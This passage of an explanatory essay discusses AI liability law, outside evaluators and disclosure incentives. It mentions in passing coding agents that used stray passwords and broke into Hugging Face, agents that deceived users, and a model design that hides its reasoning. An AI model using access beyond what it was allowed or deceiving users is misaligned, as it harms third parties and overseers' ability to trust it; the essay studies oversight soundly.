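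The presumption would be much more dangerous if combined with a rule like the one for banks. The developer could show the IVO the memo, keep it privileged, and then rely on the IVO's approval in court. The payroll company would have to overcome a presumption of care without seeing the document most likely to overcome it. The IVO might have read the memo and decided that six bad runs in 200 were acceptable, and the payroll company couldn't ask why. A fairer law would make the developer choose between keeping the memo privileged and claiming the presumption. A developer that claimed the presumption would have to disclose everything it had shown the IVO.

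The presumption is also only as reliable as the verification behind it. Suppose half of all developers are careless, and an IVO approves 95% of the careful ones and 80% of the careless ones. About 46% of the developers it approves are then careless, so its approval is almost no evidence of care. If a stricter IVO approves the same share of careful developers but only 20% of careless ones, about 17% of those it approves are careless. A court that gave both IVOs' approvals the same legal weight would reward weak verification.

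Developers would have a reason to choose the lenient IVO. Mansbach argued that competition between IVOs would improve their tests. That could happen if insurers covered the losses from bad approvals and stopped accepting them, but a developer that mainly wants legal protection will look for the easiest approval that a court will accept. Fathom criticises OpenAI's blueprint for AI governance for letting developers hire their own auditors, and thinks competition suits voluntary checks better than mandatory ones for catastrophic risks.

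### Safe harbours and stricter liability

A *safe harbour* goes further than a presumption, because it shields a company from a specified legal consequence if it meets set conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would have given AI developers a liability shield if they published information about how they train their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025).

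An Illinois bill, SB 3444, dealt with much larger harms, those involving at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer could avoid liability if it had published the required safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. *AI Liability* cites a WIRED report that OpenAI backed the bill.

Bills like these would lead developers to publish more safety reports, but a developer could qualify with a complete but unremarkable report while keeping the dangerous finding in an internal memo. The Institute for Law & AI made a related objection to a Californian proposal. It wanted developers to ask what would make their systems safe, rather than which requirements they had to meet to stop the state from proving a violation.

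Other proposals would make it easier to sue developers. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would do so for third parties, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, would impose *strict liability* for catastrophic harms, so victims would not have to prove negligence. They would keep their existing claims.

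The four approaches would give the engineer's memo very different roles, assuming that the damage was large enough for each law to apply.

| Rule | What the payroll company must show | How useful the memo is |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care | Very useful |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | Enough evidence of carelessness to overcome the IVO's approval | Possibly decisive |
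| Illinois SB 3444 | The developer acted intentionally or recklessly, or did not publish its reports | Possibly the only evidence of recklessness |
| Strict liability | The model caused the harm | Not needed to establish liability |

Strict liability gives a developer less reason to avoid writing warnings down or showing them to an evaluator, because it must pay for the harm its model causes whether or not it knew about the danger. The developer would still have a reason to hide evidence that its model caused the harm, and a written warning could increase punitive damages.

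The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which three members of Congress released in the first week of December, would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would cover the payroll company and closely fits what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. If the final text doesn't require proof of carelessness, the developer couldn't avoid liability by saying it hadn't expected the break-in. The sponsors' November outline also included civil penalties and left states free to adopt stronger protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Only one of the three sponsors is a Republican, and most of the draft's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

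In a proposal published on 30 November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wrote that developers should remain liable for the harm they cause even when they meet new federal safety requirements, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Under this proposal, injured people would keep their existing claims. The developer in the payroll case would still have its original reason to keep the memo from an evaluator, unless Congress added a narrow rule on privilege.

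### Researchers without an invitation

Researchers who test AI models without an agreement with the developer don't need the developer's files, but the testing itself can get them into legal trouble. In Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), Klyman, Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. A researcher who tried to get past a model's safeguards to see whether it would help with an attack could be breaking the developer's terms of service. The developer could close the researcher's account or sue.

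More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour. Klyman and colleagues proposed that developers adopt one for good-faith testing and that policymakers make it a priority. People who look for flaws in ordinary software already have some protection from company promises, established rules for reporting flaws, and Justice Department safeguards.

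Developers can reasonably object that a thief's first attempts look much like a researcher's. The safe harbour would need conditions, such as leaving other people's data alone and giving the developer time to fix a dangerous flaw before publishing it. Protection should not depend on whether the developer likes the results.

This kind of protection disadvantages injured people much less than a privilege for the developer would, because it adds evidence that the developer's lawyers never controlled. If an outside researcher had found that the coding agent tended to use stray passwords and had published the finding in the summer, the payroll company might have had time to secure its server.

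## What the cases let outsiders verify, and who has reason to accept it

Outside researchers can test a public model and publish their findings without permission, but evidence inside a company or a state usually reaches outsiders only on terms the discloser has accepted. How much outsiders should trust that evidence depends on what the intermediary could check and whether it had any reason to be lenient with the discloser.

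### Eight channels side by side

| Channel | Is the evidence authentic? | Is it complete? | Does it concern the system in use? | What the discloser keeps | Exposure to liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2026 pilot | METR tested the models but took many written answers on trust | Unknown | Yes, for internal models in early 2026 | Redaction, anonymity, silent exit | A plaintiff could subpoena the private reports |
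| Hugging Face inquiry | Investigators read the agents' logs | Nearly, for one week | Yes, but investigators couldn't run the main model | Questions, dates, redaction | High, because there was a known victim |
| METR inside Anthropic | Evaluators can compare records with what staff say | Better than on request, except for excluded categories | Yes, including unreleased models | Narrow redactions | Privileged papers stay out; METR's notes may not |
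| OpenAI's assessors | They examine selected models and data | Only within agreed questions | Yes, for the chosen models | Scope, redaction and, with Apollo, the staff list | An attestation is a signed statement a plaintiff could use |
| NASA's aviation reports | NASA can phone the reporter | No, because reporting is voluntary | Yes, and others can inspect the hazard | The choice to report, and anonymity | Low, except for accidents and crimes |
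| CAISI and AISI | The institutes run their own tests | Little beyond the tests | Sometimes an earlier version, or one without safeguards | The release decision, unless another agency steps in | Sharing a lawyer's memo probably ends its privilege |
| Secure enclave test | A chip signs the result | Only if a log records every run | Yes, if users can check the model's fingerprint | Approval of the program, sometimes an off switch | Anyone who obtains the signed score can use it |
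| Soviet seismic stations | Joint teams ran the instruments | No, because the host switched them off for weapons tests | Yes, through direct physical signals | The off switch | Political cost only |

In these cases, outsiders were least able to verify that the evidence was complete. An evaluator can test a model it has access to, or compare a log with an engineer's account of it, but it can't examine a record it doesn't know exists. The Hugging Face investigators were best able to check completeness because they could compare two sets of records.

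The most convincing evidence also tends to carry the most legal risk, because a company will struggle to explain away a signed test score or formal attestation if a regulator or plaintiff obtains it. Aviation is different because the FAA agreed to keep most reports out of its own enforcement cases.

True answers can also go out of date. A METR employee who ran the pilot wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that all four companies had denied using designs that let a model think in "neuralese", meaning internal signals instead of English. By September, the press was reporting that OpenAI's new Astra model had a design that made its reasoning harder to see. Someone still relying on the companies' spring answers could have been badly wrong, even if every company had told the truth.

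### When silence gives a company away

Outsiders can sometimes learn from what a company doesn't disclose. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published models in which buyers can infer nearly all of what a seller is hiding when the seller stays silent.

Suppose ten AI companies have taken the same safety test, and each got a different score from 1 (worst) to 10 (best). Everyone knows that each company has a score and could prove it without giving anything up. If all ten kept quiet, outsiders would assume that each was average, at 5.5. The companies that scored 6 to 10 would then gain by publishing. The average among the silent companies would fall to 3, so those with 4 and 5 would publish too. The remaining three would average 2, so the company with 3 would publish. The company with 2 would follow to avoid looking like the worst, and outsiders could work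 out the last score without seeing it.

Nobody has to force these companies to publish. Each one discloses because outsiders would otherwise think it worse than it is.

Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed in 1985 that this process can stall if outsiders aren't sure a company has any evidence. Suppose there are also ten companies that never took the test but would have averaged 5.5 too. They can't prove that they have no score, so a company with a 4 can stay silent and pass for one of them. The process now stops once the companies with 5 or more have published. Those with 4 or less and the ten untested companies stay silent, and together they average about 4.6, so none of the low scorers would look better by publishing.

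Disclosure can also cost a company secrets or lawsuits, which gives it other innocent reasons for silence.

The 1981 argument works best for standard tests. Outsiders expect a large developer to check whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, so a safety report that left out the result would look odd. It works worst for incidents, because outsiders usually don't know whether one happened.

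Outsiders can infer more from a developer's silence when an intermediary tells them what evidence exists. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that Anthropic has the missing material. But Anthropic gave an innocent reason for withholding it, which was that it could speed up other developers. METR also thought that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers shouldn't assume that it was all alarming.

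Apollo Research has a similar tool at OpenAI. Under the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to attest to something an employee said. OpenAI can usually find out whether a statement about its own systems is true, so a refusal would look bad. But its lawyers might still advise against signing anything, and if OpenAI refused every request, including the harmless ones, outsiders would learn nothing from a refusal.

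### What a silent exit hides

METR's pilot allowed a company to read METR's private report about it and then leave the pilot without the public finding out, which could hide a lot.

Suppose 100 companies could join an assessment, and 20 of them hold bad evidence, such as records of an agent that deceived its users. All 20 stay out of the published report. Half of the other 80 also stay out, because of the cost, cautious lawyers or a busy product launch. Of the 60 absent companies, 20 hold bad evidence, so a company's absence raises the chance that it holds such evidence from one in five to one in three. That is reason to ask the company some questions, but not to accuse it.

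Now suppose that 12 of the 60 had joined, read the evaluator's findings about them, and then left. Ten held bad evidence, and the other two left for unrelated reasons.

| Group | Bad evidence | No bad evidence | Chance of bad evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed to the end | 0 | 40 | 0% |
| Never joined | 10 | 38 | 21% |
| Left after reading the findings | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| All absent companies | 20 | 40 | 33% |

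If the evaluator announced departures, outsiders would be very suspicious of the 12 companies that left and hardly more suspicious than before of the 48 that never joined. When companies leave silently, outsiders can't tell the two groups apart, so every absent company looks like a one-in-three risk. This protects the companies that left after a bad report, but it shifts some of the suspicion onto 38 companies that did nothing wrong.

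The example assumes that evidence is either bad or harmless, that every company with bad evidence stays out or leaves, and that outsiders know how often companies with harmless evidence do the same. Real outsiders don't know these rates, which strongly affect the result. If 90% of the harmless companies stayed out, the chance that an absent company held bad evidence would be about 22%, but if 10% did, it would be about 71%. There are also only a handful of large AI developers, so averages over 100 imaginary companies are a rough guide to any one of them.

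The best argument for METR's choice is that a company expecting bad findings would probably refuse to join if the public would hear about its exit. If all 12 had stayed away for this reason, the public would be back to a one-in-three chance of a problem at each absent company. The evaluator would have seen nothing, and the ten companies with a problem would have missed a private report that might have helped them fix it.

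A deadline for silent departures might keep most of the benefit. Companies could leave silently while the evaluator was gathering evidence, but the evaluator would announce any departure after a company had read the findings, so no company could read a damning report and leave unnoticed. Some companies would still leave just before the deadline, especially if their own staff had already guessed the result.

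### Who picks the evaluator, and who can cut it off

A company that stays in an evaluation to the end may still have chosen a friendly evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their evaluators, and they can set demanding terms because the evaluators need access more than the companies need any particular evaluator. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, makes this point in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. He thinks the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

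The short time evaluators get suggests Kokotajlo is right about the imbalance. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, agreed to test OpenAI's Astra in five business days before its release but got only four. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

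A company that dislikes an evaluator's work can offer less access next time, or remove the employees the evaluator relies on, without openly ending the arrangement. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni feared that their dismissals would lead to much narrower access for outside auditors. They also wrote that OpenAI was developing its internal policies for the Hugging Face inquiry while the inquiry was going on. If so, neither the evaluators nor the staff who helped them could have known exactly what the company would later object to.

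Governments can block an evaluator's access too. In October 2026, the Trump administration lifted a block on American AI companies giving Britain's AISI early access to their models, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). AISI answers to the British government and doesn't need any company's money, but its access had depended on the US government.

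NASA is in a stronger position with pilots. The FAA pays for the programme, and a pilot who dislikes how NASA handled a report can't replace NASA with someone more sympathetic. An AI evaluator would have similar protection if a regulator chose it and the company couldn't refuse the choice. The company might then complain that the evaluator was working for the regulator. AI companies may already see a government institute that way.

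An evaluator also needs someone to act on what it finds. METR's board and donors can hold METR to account, but they can't make Anthropic change anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about developing AI.

### Who pays

Companies usually pay for their own financial audits, and this arrangement has sometimes failed badly. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company it was auditing, and ignored signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, use this example to argue that AI assessors shouldn't depend on the companies they assess. They add that, according to research on financial auditing, such incentives bias findings towards what managers want, even without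 outright fraud.

Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, but accepted part of this argument when it announced the arrangement, saying that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture also has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. This resembles Andersen's position at Enron, though there is no evidence that Accenture has softened any finding. When NPR asked about the two roles, Accenture pointed to press releases that didn't address the possible conflict.

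Companies have shared the cost of inspection before. After a boiler explosion killed someone at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which now certify cars and medical devices, to this association. A common fund makes it harder for any one company to punish an inspector by withholding a fee. Such a fund would work less well in AI, where a few very large developers would supply most of the money and might all want the same lenient inspector.

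METR refuses payment from AI companies. Most of its income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Its rules on donations have become stricter. In a fundraising post, Barnes, who founded the group, wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now says it can't accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies.

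METR accepts a great deal of free access to AI companies' models, worth roughly $400,000 in the Hugging Face inquiry alone. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR conceded that free computing and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It also shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some people who worked on the evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

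Joe Bak-Coleman, who writes about conflicts of interest in AI research, thinks the problem goes beyond METR. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support supposedly independent evaluators. Staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if BP and Shell had similar links to the groups that checked on them.

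The question is fair, but a distant donor has much less power over a particular report than a client who can cancel a contract. Some of the links are also hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on nuclear systems and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers. An evaluator with no such links might not know where to look for problems.

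Bak-Coleman replies that independence depends partly on how the arrangement looks to a reasonable outsider, regardless of anyone's intentions. Under METR's own conflict policy, staff should similarly ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details of a conflict.

The direction in which a conflict of interest would bias a result also matters. METR depends on access, which gives it a reason to be lenient, so its finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled is more credible than a reassuring finding would have been. But METR says its mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, and a reader who considers such fears overblown may suspect it of exaggerating. That reader has more reason to trust METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day.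 In it, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, though it thought they might plausibly have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds.

### Job offers and a $5 billion bid

Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, has closer commercial ties to the companies than METR does. OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand why the company's AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had looked at buying the firm for $5 billion or more. That would have been more than four times investors' February valuation of Goodfire.

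OpenAI and Goodfire didn't agree on an acquisition. IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* that Goodfire's managers thought the firm might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

Goodfire's host, OpenAI, is therefore a former suitor and possible customer, and Goodfire has also taken money from OpenAI's competitor. These opposing interests may partly cancel out, but an outsider cannot measure that. This conflict of interest matters less than it would for Apollo or METR because Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It would matter much more if OpenAI cited the findings to a regulator as proof that a model was safe.

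The AEF-1 standard deals with some of these conflicts. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake, if Anthropic still holds one, but wouldn't forbid the arrangement.

It also asks whether evaluation staff *simultaneously* work for the company or its direct competitors, which leaves out people who have just left or are about to join. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR correctly answered "No" to this question. METR disclosed the talks elsewhere, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures, but a reader who checked only that answer wouldn't have learned of them.

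Scientific journals and medical societies have stricter rules that evaluators could copy. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Two American heart associations let an expert with ties to a relevant company or its competitor discuss a recommendation but not vote on it. Under a similar rule, an evaluator discussing a job with Anthropic could explain the data to colleagues but couldn't help decide what METR concluded. That seems better than banning the person from the evaluation, because the field is small and someone who knows Anthropic well may spot things that others miss.

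### The evaluators' own conditions

On 18 September 2026, AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind AEF-1, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter setting out its terms for working inside companies. Geoffrey Hinton and many evaluators signed it after the companies promised to let evaluators in.

The signatories wanted evaluators to control their own findings, to be free of developer ownership, and to have no other significant business with developers. Accenture's deal to promote Anthropic's tools appears to break the last condition, and Goodfire might break it too if it sells enough of its technology to the companies it assesses.

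Other conditions deal with what happens after a bad finding. Evaluators should be able to speak to a company's board without managers filtering the message, be protected from retaliatory lawsuits, and keep their funding if the company dislikes their conclusions. Redactions should also expire after a time. This would be especially useful because a technical secret that is valuable to a rival may be worth little a year later, and outsiders could then check whether the evaluator had described it fairly.

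Many of the signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, so they were partly asking for better terms for themselves, though that doesn't make the terms wrong. The bigger weakness is that a company can praise the letter and then sign a contract that falls well short of it. The letter gives AEF-1 as one example of how to standardise such terms, but AEF-1 is voluntary, so evaluators can't use it to make a company accept them.

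About 400 scientists wrote a separate letter in October calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious security incidents. They argued that voluntary commitments weren't enough. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, didn't sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of an existential threat. Even if he is right, an outside body could be useful, since aviation regulators also spend much of their time on engineering failures.

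### Labels for how much an audit can prove

Readers could judge a result more easily if it came with a standard label for how deep the check went. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. In January 2026, they recommended the first level as a starting point for developers of advanced AI generally, and the second as a near-term goal for those closest to the frontier. At the second level, an auditor would see more private information than at the first, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company.

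They also proposed ways to keep auditors honest:

- Auditors would disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit.
- Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor.
- People moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period.
- A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

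The last proposal is modelled on the American board that has overseen financial auditors since the Enron scandal. Independent verification organisations would need similar supervision.

Labels would stop a company from presenting a week of tests as a full audit. The main objection is that the recipients who trust the company least need the levels that don't exist yet. A rival government, for example, would want the fourth level, which is meant to rule out serious deception by the company. A customer might also see the word "audited" and never ask about the level.

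### Checking a company against its own promises

A *compliance review* is narrower and checks whether a company is following its published safety framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) sets out options for who would do the review, what the reviewer would see, how to judge compliance, what to publish and when, and how the findings should affect decisions about a model. For each question it offers minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, so a company could start small.

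Suppose a framework requires a company to test every new model for hacking ability before staff use it internally. A reviewer could list the models, find when staff first used each one, and check whether the test came earlier. The reviewer would need access to internal records but would have to make few difficult judgements about how dangerous the models are. None of OpenAI's four embedded assessments covers whether the company keeps its commitments, so a review like this would fill a gap.

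The paper acknowledges that reviews could create security risks, add costs and damage a company's reputation, and suggests using methods from other industries to limit these problems. The risk to reputation is partly desirable, since a review that could never embarrass a company would give outsiders little reassurance.

A more serious objection is that the company writes the rules it is reviewed against. A company that promises to "consider" safety tests will pass more easily than one that promises to run them, and a bad review might persuade the stricter company to weaken its framework. Vague rules also leave room for honest disagreement. METR and Anthropic had access to much of the same evidence but disagreed about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed the early warning threshold. A reviewer can report such a dispute, but someone else has to decide which interpretation applies.

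### Opening the research to everyone

The METR employee who ran the pilot has described how much even a well-connected intermediary misses. METR had to plan its argument about risk before it saw most of the evidence, then write questions clearly related to that argument. It couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff checked the answers before METR received them. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss what it had learned, and the people it later consulted raised many new considerations. On Planned Obsolescence, the employee quotes a friend who compared the process to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door, without seeing the blueprints.

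The AI Futures Project has proposed an alternative called "total research transparency", as part of a plan for the United States and China to regulate advanced AI together. Outsiders could see almost anything a company's AI researchers can see, including training code and model designs, and run any experiment those researchers can run. Model weights, customer data and a small amount of other sensitive information would stay secret.

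This would remove most of the problems with intermediaries. Nobody would have to trust METR's summary of a redacted passage, because anyone could read the passage. Researchers at rival companies, who have the expertise and a motive to find fault, could check whether a company was keeping its promises. A company would also find it much harder to build secret loyalties into an AI system that a government or army might later depend on.

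The main objection is that companies would lose trade secrets worth enormous sums and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Without limits on development, openness could also make AI more dangerous, since slower developers could copy the methods of faster ones. Anthropic gave a version of this reason for its redactions in November. Under the plan, the two countries would regulate development jointly to address this, but openness would then depend on a treaty that doesn't exist.

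The METR employee finds total transparency appealing but thinks the world will probably have to settle for a more limited system of outside auditing. The employee is especially keen on embedded assessments. METR's six people at Anthropic already have a small part of the access the proposal would give everyone, because they can look through many internal tools without first guessing what they will find.
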